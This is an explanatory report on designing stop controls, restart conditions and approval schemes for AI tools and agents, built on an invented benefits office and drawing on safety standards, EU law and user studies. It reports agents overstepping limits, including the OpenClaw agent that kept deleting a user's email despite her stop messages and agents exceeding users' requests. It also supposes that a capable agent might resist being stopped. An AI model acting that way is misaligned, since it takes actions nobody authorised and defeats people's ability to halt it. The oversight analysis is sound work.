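Cutting a machine's power isn't always the safest way to stop it. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. The standard doesn't apply to office software, but the distinction is useful there too. Suppose the benefits tool also restores payments automatically when claimants send in missing documents.

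| Category | In a machine | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | Shut down the tool's server |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Block new suspensions, finish restoring payments, then shut down the server |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Block new suspensions and leave the rest of the tool running |

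A category 0 stop suits a machine that becomes harmless without power. But a crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet would drop its load, and a heavy spinning part may take longer to stop by coasting than with the motor braking it. In the office, claimants who had just sent in their documents would go without money after a category 0 stop.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires a stop that a person can trigger with a single action and that overrides the machine's other functions. It allows category 0 or 1 but excludes category 2, because a machine that still has power could move again. Leaving the tool running poses a similar risk for the office, because safety then depends entirely on the block in the payment system.

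Chemical plants need more elaborate stops. A reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or still reacting, and closing the wrong valve first can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent. Engineers therefore fix the order of a shutdown in advance. When a measurement crosses a set limit, a separate safety system of sensors, control logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Engineers commonly design this system so that losing power or a signal also moves the plant towards that state.

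The safe state also has to last. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Keeping the train stopped had depended on equipment that other people had good reason to turn off.

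For the benefits office, a written definition of the safe state could have four parts:

- Every household is paid according to the last decision that a caseworker confirmed.
- No new suspension or letter leaves the office without a caseworker's approval.
- Claimants who send in documents still get their payments back.
- All this holds overnight with nobody at work and the tool's server off.

The payment system receives its fixed list at 17:45, so shutting down the tool at 17:50 would not stop any of that evening's suspensions. Until 17:45, blocking the tool is enough. After that, the payments manager also has to remove the new suspensions from the list or delay the run.

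### What an AI agent leaves behind

An AI agent is harder to bring to a safe state because it works through other organisations' systems. Suppose the person on duty at the hypothetical retailer decides at 02:15 to stop the agent that restocks its shops. Shutting down its server would leave several things unfinished or still running, so the retailer has a fixed sequence:

1. **Block new orders.** The ordering software refuses anything further from the agent.
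2. **Cancel queued jobs.** The agent has already scheduled 30 orders for 06:00 on a supplier's website, and they will go out even if the agent is off.
3. **Settle actions in progress.** The agent has paid for one order but not yet entered the delivery address. A person completes the order or cancels it.
4. **Withdraw credentials.** The retailer cancels the agent's passwords and access keys. Some keys work until they expire, so it also asks suppliers to end any open sessions.
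5. **Find other copies.** A standby server starts the agent again when the main one fails, and a developer has left a test copy running with real supplier accounts.
6. **Save the logs, then shut down the servers.** An abrupt power cut could damage the records that the retailer needs to find out what happened.

Whether to let actions in progress finish depends on whether finishing or interrupting them is more dangerous. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Similarly, the retailer should let the agent finish an order it has already started. But if the agent were sending customers' data to strangers, the retailer should withdraw the agent's credentials first and deal with broken transactions later.

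Copies of the agent are easy to forget because a standby server normally makes a system more reliable. The retailer needs a list of every place the agent can run and every account it can use, and has to update it whenever someone adds a place or an account. A sufficiently capable agent might also resist being stopped, so the controls should not depend on its cooperation.

None of these steps undoes an order that a supplier has already delivered. To do that, the retailer needs a reversal procedure like the one for single decisions, but on a larger scale.

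### What replaces the system meanwhile

A stop is much easier to order if the organisation can manage without the system. McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, and the June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 illustrates why. The model was unavailable worldwide from 12 June until 1 July. It had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Losing an older model for nearly three weeks would be much more disruptive.

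Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. The benefits office could set its minimum as paying every household on time and processing new documents within two days.

Its caseworkers can review 75 claims a day with or without the tool, but they would find far fewer overpayments without it. About nine in ten of the suspensions the tool recommends are right, so 75 reviews normally lead to about 67 correct suspensions. If one in twenty of all claims is wrong, reviewing 75 claims chosen at random would lead to about four. If the tool were stopped for ten working days, about 640 overpayments would continue that the office would otherwise have ended. The tool can find most of them after the restart, and the office can recover some of the money, but a manager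 who first hears this number during an emergency may hesitate to stop the tool.

The replacement also has to be independent of the system it replaces. If the office's backup is an older version of the tool that reads the same wage file, it will make the same mistake. Caseworkers need a way to access claims and payslips when the tool is off, and occasional practice at choosing claims themselves.

### A working legal model in financial trading

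EU law already specifies in detail a stop for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, a firm must have "kill functionality", which means it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to.

The same article requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. This makes a narrow stop possible. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a page in a trading software company's manual, describes a dedicated screen where a user can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm. The software then asks the user to confirm. The extra click takes a second or two, but without it a slip could cancel every client's orders instead of one client's.

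ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, allows a firm with several trading systems to stop them through a combination of switches and procedures, as long as one decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset. A deployer of several AI systems could adopt the same test. Staff could press one button or make three telephone calls, provided that nobody has to seek a second decision halfway through.

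Other articles of RTS 6 require that alerts appear within five seconds of the event, and that compliance staff have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions, and must have another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions, because the kill function cancels only unfilled orders. A kill function could have limited Knight Capital's losses in 2012, but it could not have removed the billions of dollars of shares the firm had already bought.

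The law also requires a second stop that a different party controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for instance when the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them. For the benefits office, the equivalent would be a payments team that can block new suspensions when the tool's own stop control fails.

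AI deployers can't fully copy the way exchanges cancel orders, because an order has a standard format, an identification number and a venue that can cancel it, while an AI-written letter to a landlord has none of these. This approach works best where a system's outputs wait in a queue before they take effect. A deployer can often create such a queue by holding outputs before release.

### How to confirm that the system has stopped

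On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed whether the control system was sending the valve the signal to open, not whether the valve was open. When the light went out, the operators concluded that the valve was shut. High temperatures in the pipe behind the valve were a clue, but the operators were used to them because of earlier leaks. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone closed a backup valve. About half of the reactor core melted.

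A "System stopped" message can mislead in the same way if the software displays it as soon as someone presses the button. As with a single override, the evidence has to come from where the effect occurs. RTS 6 applies this principle to trading by requiring a firm to compare its own logs with the trading venues' information about its outstanding orders, in real time where the venues provide that information in real time.

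The benefits office's screen could show the command and the actual state on separate lines:

- Stop requested at 10:02 by the team leader.
- Payment system has refused changes from the tool since 10:03.
- New suspensions in tonight's payment run: 0.

The office can also send a recommendation for a made-up test claim and check that the payment system refuses it. This is better evidence that the stop worked than a screen with no new recommendations, because the tool may just have nothing to recommend for a few minutes.

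If the payment system doesn't respond, the screen should display "not confirmed", and staff should assume that the tool is still running. A Victorian railway rule book from 1898 had a similar rule. Crews placed small explosive charges on the track to warn drivers of a stationary train ahead. A driver who heard one explode but saw no further signal had to treat the absence of a signal as a danger signal.

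The person who triggers the stop needs confirmation too. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little sign of a response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez notes that the alarm had worked as designed. A caseworker who presses stop and sees nothing happen may try something more drastic, such as asking the IT department to disconnect the whole payment system.

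### What must be true before restart

Releasing the stop should not start the system again. Under ISO 13850, resetting a machine's emergency stop only permits a restart, and a person has to start the machine separately. RTS 6 has a similar rule for algorithms that repeat a trade too many times. The trading system automatically disables them until a designated member of staff enables them again.

The rules for aircraft are more demanding. The US regulator grounded the 737 MAX without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrective actions every aircraft needed before flying again, including changes to the flight-control software. Pilots also needed new training. In both this grounding and that of the Boeing 787 in 2013, the return depended on evidence that the risk was gone. Neither required a finished accident investigation, as Perez points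 out. Anthropic's models came back in a similar way. The government had justified its order by citing a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method, then restored access in stages, ending on 1 July 2026.

A deployer should write its restart conditions before the first stop, because pressure to resume grows with every day of backlog. For the benefits office, they might be:

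- The office knows the cause, or has a control that would catch the same fault again.
- The supplier has corrected the fault, and the office has tested the correction on the claims that went wrong.
- Every household that lost money through the fault has been paid.
- The head of the office has approved the restart in writing.

The first condition allows for faults that nobody can fully explain. If the wage file doubles again for unknown reasons, an automatic check that rejects files with duplicate entries may be enough to make restarting safe. The second condition protects against a supplier who tests only on its own data and then reports that the problem is fixed.

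After a three-day stop, the office has 360 recommendations on hold, and some are based on the faulty file. Releasing them all would give the caseworkers almost five days of work and could put wrong suspensions back in the queue. It is safer to delete them from the queue, keep a copy for the investigation, and have the tool reassess the claims with correct data.

The office then restarts in stages. On the first day, it accepts only 30 recommendations and reviews all of them, which takes six hours of staff time. It expects about three to be wrong. If more than five are, it stops the tool again. A tool working normally would exceed that limit about 7 times in 100, but an unnecessary stop is better than repeating the fault on 120 households. If the first day goes well, the office moves up to 75 recommendations, the most its caseworkers can review in a day.

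## Approving and interrupting AI agents

A benefits tool's recommendation is a single decision, but an AI agent's work is harder to divide up. Suppose the invented benefits office replaces its tool with an agent that handles all 120 of the day's claims. For each claim, the agent reads six records, drafts a letter, sends it and suspends the payment, which makes nine actions per claim and 1,080 a day. If the three caseworkers spent their combined 900 minutes approving actions, they would have 50 seconds for each one.

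Most of these actions are harmless on their own, and it is often unclear which one causes the harm. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, gives the example of an agent that can read, export and delete data. Each step might pass a safety check, but together they are a typical way to steal data. Harm can also build up gradually. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that answers dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but occasionally reviewing overall patterns would not be detailed enough to protect what she cares about, such as confidentiality.

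Agents also affect systems that the overseer isn't looking at. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a coding agent can delete data or expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. In the benefits office, a suspension could be correct even though the agent had opened a neighbour's file to decide on it.

### Four arrangements compared

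The office could have caseworkers approve every action, approve only listed kinds of action, approve a plan for each claim, or watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary.

| Arrangement | Workload in the invented office | Typical failure | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 1,080 prompts a day, 50 seconds each | People approve out of habit | Almost every prompt gets a yes within a second or two |
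| Approve listed kinds (here, sending and suspending) | 240 prompts, under 4 minutes each | The list allows too much, or allowed actions combine to cause harm | Complaints lead back to actions that nobody had to approve |
| Approve a plan | 120 plans, 7.5 minutes each | The agent departs from the plan or meets something the plan didn't foresee | The log contains actions that match no approved step |
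| Let it run and interrupt | No prompts, but 3.6 actions a minute to watch over five hours | The person notices too late, or the stop doesn't work | Many actions occur between the first wrong one and the halt |

The office can combine these. The 17 experienced software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards.

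### Approving every action

An agent can stop before each action, show it to the user and wait for a yes or no. Most of the evidence on this arrangement comes from coding agents such as Claude Code, which originally asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 per cent. These rates could mean that most commands are safe. Users do reject some requests, including 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

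To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is known as approval fatigue.

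The testers had no files of their own to lose, so people working on real projects might catch more. Low stakes don't explain the decline within a session, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. At 50 seconds per prompt, a caseworker in the invented office would finish the fiftieth prompt after 42 minutes.

Some prompts also don't contain enough information for a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 reports, and an uninformative prompt contributed in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A benefits agent's prompt "Send letter 4471?" has the same fault unless the screen shows the letter.

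In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, Wu and colleagues found that 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) did become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, but the survey suggests that a deployer shouldn't count on warnings having that effect.

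### Approving only listed kinds of action

One way to oversee an agent is to decide in advance which actions it may take freely, which it must ask about and which it may never take. Software then checks each action against these rules. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions partly by how easy they are to undo. The agent can read files without asking because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files in the project folder without asking because the user can review those edits through version control. An AI classifier checks most other actions.

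If few actions are irreversible, people need to approve only a few. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible. But almost half of the sample was in software engineering. For the benefits agent, two of the nine actions per claim (22 per cent) are hard to undo.

People who write their own lists of allowed commands often allow too much. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

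Others write rules that leave the decision for later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

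The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions. That was 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Participants in the third group had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't establish why this group blocked fewer of them. Writing the rules may have made people feel already protected.

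Approving every action worked much better in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's. A likely reason is that Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, seven of which were excessive. In ordinary use, bad requests are rare, so people stop expecting them.

An automated reviewer doesn't tire. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, missing 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic says that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the reviewer is arguably a step backwards. Article 14 also requires oversight by people, so the benefits office could use such a reviewer to block actions or refer them to caseworkers,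 but not to replace the caseworkers.

### Approving a plan in advance

The agent lists what it intends to do, a person corrects or approves the list, and the agent carries it out. People make fewer decisions this way and have more context for each one. A caseworker might approve a plan to compare the wage record with the payslips and, if earnings exceed the limit, send a letter and suspend the payment.

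A sound plan can still leave a gap. If the latest payslip is missing, the agent might use last year's. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user of a shared computer cluster told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. A plan that said "cancel the job" would have covered that action. Plans therefore need to name the specific claim, letter and payment, and software should refuse any step that doesn't match.

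Long plans also need checkpoints. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier research in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the final result, because one early mistake can spread and force a restart.

### Letting the agent run

In the last arrangement, the agent works without asking for approval, and a person follows its log or waits for alerts. Claude Code users move towards this as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

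Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions people stopped in time.

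The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. In the invented office, 45 unwatched minutes would cover 162 actions, or 18 complete claims.

Following an agent closely is also tiring. Several people interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped the agent's explanations because there was too much to read. Checking the result afterwards can miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. A deployer therefore can't rely on overseers to know when they have checked enough.

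### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had to run to her computer to stop an agent that was deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that takes orders through chat apps. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

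Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a conversation to fit the model's limits. The shortened record left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails. It continued despite the messages from her that Willison (2026) describes. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and she then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03.

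OpenClaw did have a stop control that didn't depend on the model following instructions. An earlier copy of OpenClaw's documentation lists a Stop button and a few exact messages, including "/stop", "stop" and "abort". Yue's messages weren't on that list, which is probably why they reached the model as ordinary conversation. The next version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw release notes, 2026). It came out within two days of her post, according to the OpenClaw Newsletter (2026).

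OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her orders. But a listed phrase works only if it is the whole message, and "stop deleting my email" is not on the list. By default, any other message sent during a run only steers the agent, starting at the model's next step. To end a background process, the user has to ask the agent.

Asking an agent to stop works only if the agent receives the message, interprets it correctly and complies. A control, such as ending the program or blocking the next deletion at the mailbox, doesn't depend on the agent doing any of these things. Yue's original instruction had the same weakness as her later messages. If the agent's account had been able to read email but not delete it, the agent couldn't have deleted anything even after losing the instruction. Revoking the account's access would also have stopped the deletions,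 provided she could do it from her phone.

A deployer can test for both problems before launch. It can trigger the stop while the agent is busy and count the actions that still take effect. It should also run the test with as much data as the agent will handle in real use, since Yue's smaller test inbox didn't trigger compaction.

### The legal debate about agents

The AI Act doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Lawyers and researchers disagree about how Article 14 applies to agents.

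*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act is a poor fit for AI agents because it tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a defined role. An agent that chooses its own tools and steps strains all these assumptions. The Act's oversight rules also presuppose a degree of human control that is hard to establish over a system meant to work largely alone.

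Even if all of this is true, the problem may lie with the agent. Article 14 ties oversight to a system's risks and autonomy, and the Act's definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy". If nobody can oversee a particular agent, the Act may rule it out for high-risk work. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. For the benefits office, this is a reason to buy an agent with a narrower task.

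*Article 14 at runtime* proposes setting the level of oversight for each action. The system would permit each consequential action, refuse it or send it to a person, and record the reason. Nannini and colleagues offer some support for this. In their view, an agent's legal obligations depend on its field of use, its external actions and whose rights they affect, so a provider should start with a complete inventory of those actions.

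Remy Wehrung, a commenter on the forum, objects that this starts too late, and that the first question should be why anyone gave one agent permission to read, export and delete data. Wehrung also warns against requiring prior authorisation for everything, pointing out that nobody regulates banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post and promotes an open-source tool for this purpose, replies that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a small fraction to people. That answers the concern about workload, but a deployer still has to justify the combination of permissions. Sirkkavaara accepts that this justification happens earlier, when someone grants them.

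Anthropic likewise opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run with fewer interruptions, but the 5 per cent catch rate after 50 prompts supports its argument.

Baum and colleagues defend limits agreed in advance, which they call anticipatory oversight. The limits include values, rules and conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. Managers delegate to staff in a similar way, but they can ask an employee whether the instructions make sense and rely on professional training to fill the gaps. An agent needs to be told explicitly what is expected of it. They consider anticipatory oversight arguably in line with Article 14, and hold that the person who sets the limits remains answerable for what the agent does, even when that person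 is not at fault.

Anticipatory oversight can create an illusion of control, as Baum and colleagues themselves discuss. An office can write careful limits and feel safe while the agent misreads or loses them, as OpenClaw lost Yue's instruction. Article 14 also requires a way to interrupt the system during use, which advance rules don't provide. Baum and colleagues therefore present anticipatory oversight as an addition to live intervention. Their case is most convincing when software outside the model enforces the limits and a person can still stop the agent.

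### A permission table for the benefits agent

The invented office could combine these ideas in one table.

| Action | Permission | What enforces it | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Allowed for the day's claims, one claim at a time | Access rights in the case system | When the agent requests any other file |
| Draft letters | Allowed | Drafts go to a folder that the mailing system can't read | Not until the agent wants to send the letter |
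| Send letters | Ask | The mailing system sends only what a caseworker has released, to the address on the claim | For every letter, with the full text on screen |
| Suspend payments | Ask | The payment system accepts suspensions only from a caseworker's login | For every suspension, after working out the entitlement |
| Anything else | Never | The agent's account has no other rights | Only the head of the office can change the table |

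Reading and drafting make up seven of the nine actions per claim, so 840 of the day's 1,080 actions need no approval. Because a claim's letter and suspension depend on the same judgement, a caseworker can decide on both together, which reduces the remaining 240 approvals to 120 decisions. But the team can review only 75 claims a day, so the agent doesn't solve the office's staff shortage.

The table also limits harmful combinations of permissions. An agent that could read any file and send any letter might put one claimant's earnings in a letter to another claimant. Letting the agent open only one claim at a time makes this less likely. It might still remember details from the previous claim, so the office should start a fresh session for each one.

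After a few months, the office might let the agent send a standard acknowledgement without asking, because a mistaken one does little harm. It should not let the agent make suspensions without asking just because caseworkers approve 97 per cent of them. The approval rate could be that high because the agent is reliable or because the caseworkers have stopped reading the requests.

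## Giving the deployer's staff the access, authority and information to intervene

A permission table like the one for the benefits agent assigns decisions to people, but those people also need accounts that let them act, managers who accept their decisions, and enough information to disagree with the system's output. Much of this depends on what the provider supplies with the software.

### What the instructions for use should contain

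Article 13(3) of the AI Act requires the provider to describe the human oversight measures in the instructions for use, including any it leaves to the deployer under Article 14(3)(b). The instructions must also cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and its maintenance, including software updates. The required contents include the computing power and hardware the system needs, but not the number of people it needs or how long an override takes, so a buyer has to ask the provider about both.

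For the invented benefits office, the difference between vague and usable instructions might look like this.

| Subject | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | "Accuracy may vary" | In tests, 22 in 100 recommendations were wrong for people with irregular earnings, and 7 in 100 for everyone else |
| Thresholds | "Monitor for unusual activity" | More than 150 recommendations in a day probably means a data fault, so hold them all |
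| Account rights | "Authorised users can intervene" | Overriding needs the "decide" right and blocking needs the "control" right; new accounts have neither |
| Override | "Users retain full control" | Change "suspend" to "continue" and wait for the payment system's confirmation |
| Stop | "Contact support" | Press "block new suspensions"; the tool goes on restoring payments |
| Time taken | "Changes apply promptly" | Both controls take effect within a minute, but neither affects tonight's payments after 17:45 |
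| Staffing | "Ensure adequate resources" | Each review takes about 12 minutes, so 120 recommendations need 24 staff hours a day |

The last row alone could change the office's decision to buy, because the office would learn before signing that reviews need 24 staff hours a day and it has only 15.

Some providers don't have the information to fill in the first row. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into questions for developers of recruitment software. They chose a difficult case, in which the software relies on another company's general-purpose AI model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that sells the software is responsible for its compliance, but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The deployer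 then lacks that information too, and may struggle to oversee the system. A buyer should therefore ask which parts of the product the provider doesn't control, and how the provider would find out if one of them changed.

### When hosted software takes a control away

Hosted software runs on the supplier's servers, and customers use it through a browser. The supplier decides which functions each customer gets and can change them overnight, so even good instructions may describe a control that a customer doesn't have.

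Sometimes only the supplier can pause the system. For example, an office's "pause" button might send a request to the supplier's support desk, which closes at 17:00, an hour before the payment run.

In another case, the override costs extra. The office's licence lets caseworkers mark a recommendation as wrong, but to send "continue" to the payment system they need an "integration module" at €18,000 a year. Nobody noticed this during the sales demonstration because the supplier's account had every module. Such an offer is hard to reconcile with Article 14(4), but deployers can raise the problem much more easily before signing than afterwards.

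An update can also remove a control that worked when the deployer bought the system. Suppose a redesign drops the option to hold many claims at once. If holding one claim takes 30 seconds, a caseworker would need three hours and twenty minutes to hold them all on a morning with 400 recommendations.

| Failure | Acceptance test that reveals it | Contract term that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supplier can pause the system | At 17:15, the team leader blocks new suspensions without calling the supplier, and the payments team checks that the block works | The office can block the tool's changes itself, and the supplier answers emergency calls until 18:00 |
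| The override needs a paid module | Caseworkers override a test claim using the office's own accounts and the licence in the quote | The price includes every control described in the instructions, for every overseer and deputy |
| An update removes a control | The office repeats all its tests on a copy of each new version | The supplier gives 30 days' notice, removes no oversight control without written consent, and lets the office leave without penalty if it does |

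Ordinary caseworkers should run the acceptance test with only the instructions and their normal logins. If the supplier's trainer stands beside them, the test measures the trainer's knowledge. The office could ask two caseworkers to override one claim, hold forty and block all new suspensions, then check each result in the payment system. It should withhold part of the price until they succeed within the times given in the instructions.

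A supplier with hundreds of customers may refuse to give one benefits office a say over its updates. The office then needs a control that the supplier can't remove, such as a block in the office's own payment system. If the office can't get that either, it should buy a different tool.

Staff can also lose account rights without any change to the software. The invented office needs at least five accounts with override rights, for three caseworkers, the team leader and a deputy. If the licence covers only three people, the deputy will probably borrow a colleague's password, and the log will show the wrong person. Some systems deactivate accounts that nobody has used for 90 days. The deputy and anyone whose only job is to press stop are most likely to be affected. If every account holder logged in monthly and pressed the stop control in a test copy, the office would discover any deactivated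 account before an emergency.

### An override in name only

Suppose all the accounts work, but caseworkers must get the fraud team's agreement before they continue a payment. The fraud team answers within three hours. Any override requested after 14:45 may then miss the 17:45 cut-off, so caseworkers can't count on being able to intervene during the last three hours before it.

A quota has a less visible effect. If the office expects its three caseworkers to clear all 120 recommendations, each has to finish 40 files in 300 minutes. A caseworker who spends 40 minutes on a self-employed claimant has less than seven minutes for each of the other 39. No rule forbids the long review, but the caseworker must then review the remaining files less carefully or miss the target.

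Having to justify each disagreement with the system to a manager can be just as discouraging, even if the manager always agrees. A caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation doesn't have to justify it. Asking for written reasons for accepting recommendations as well as rejecting them makes the paperwork equal, but it doesn't help much if the person reading the reasons also decides on promotions and has promised the head of the office a smaller backlog.

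An overseer's terms of employment also affect how freely they can intervene. McClune's opinion column *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (2026) describes companies that dismissed senior staff to pay for AI and then rehired them as contractors to supervise it. These contractors may be the best-qualified overseers available, but a company can easily drop them after a few inconvenient overrides.

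To test whether staff authority is only nominal, a deployer can ask whether a caseworker would now be better or worse off for having made ten more correct overrides last year. If the caseworker would be worse off, because of a missed target or a strained relationship with the manager, the deployer should change the target before buying better software.

### The rule in the Platform Work Directive

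Article 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, deals directly with this problem. It covers digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, which use software to assign work, set pay and suspend accounts. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee these decisions and evaluate their effects. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions", and protection from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

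The AI Act's similar rule for deployers doesn't protect overseers from reprisals. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of it, but that would rarely help overseers, since a caseworker who changes "suspend" to "continue" isn't reporting an infringement.

Article 10 also requires the platform to act on some of the overseers' findings. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how individual automated decisions affect workers. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the system or no longer using it. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is therefore a gate for the most serious decisions and a switch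 for the rest.

A survey of platform workers in Texas suggests why account decisions get this treatment. Nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

The directive doesn't define "sufficient human resources", so a platform with one overseer for ten thousand couriers could claim to comply. It also doesn't explain how an employer may deal with an overseer who is bad at the job. It would be sensible to let the employer act on errors that an independent second review confirms, whether the overseer accepted or overrode the system's decision, but never on how often the overseer disagreed with the system.

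Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver count cited by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three, leaving out Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Haász reports that about ten more states had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive.

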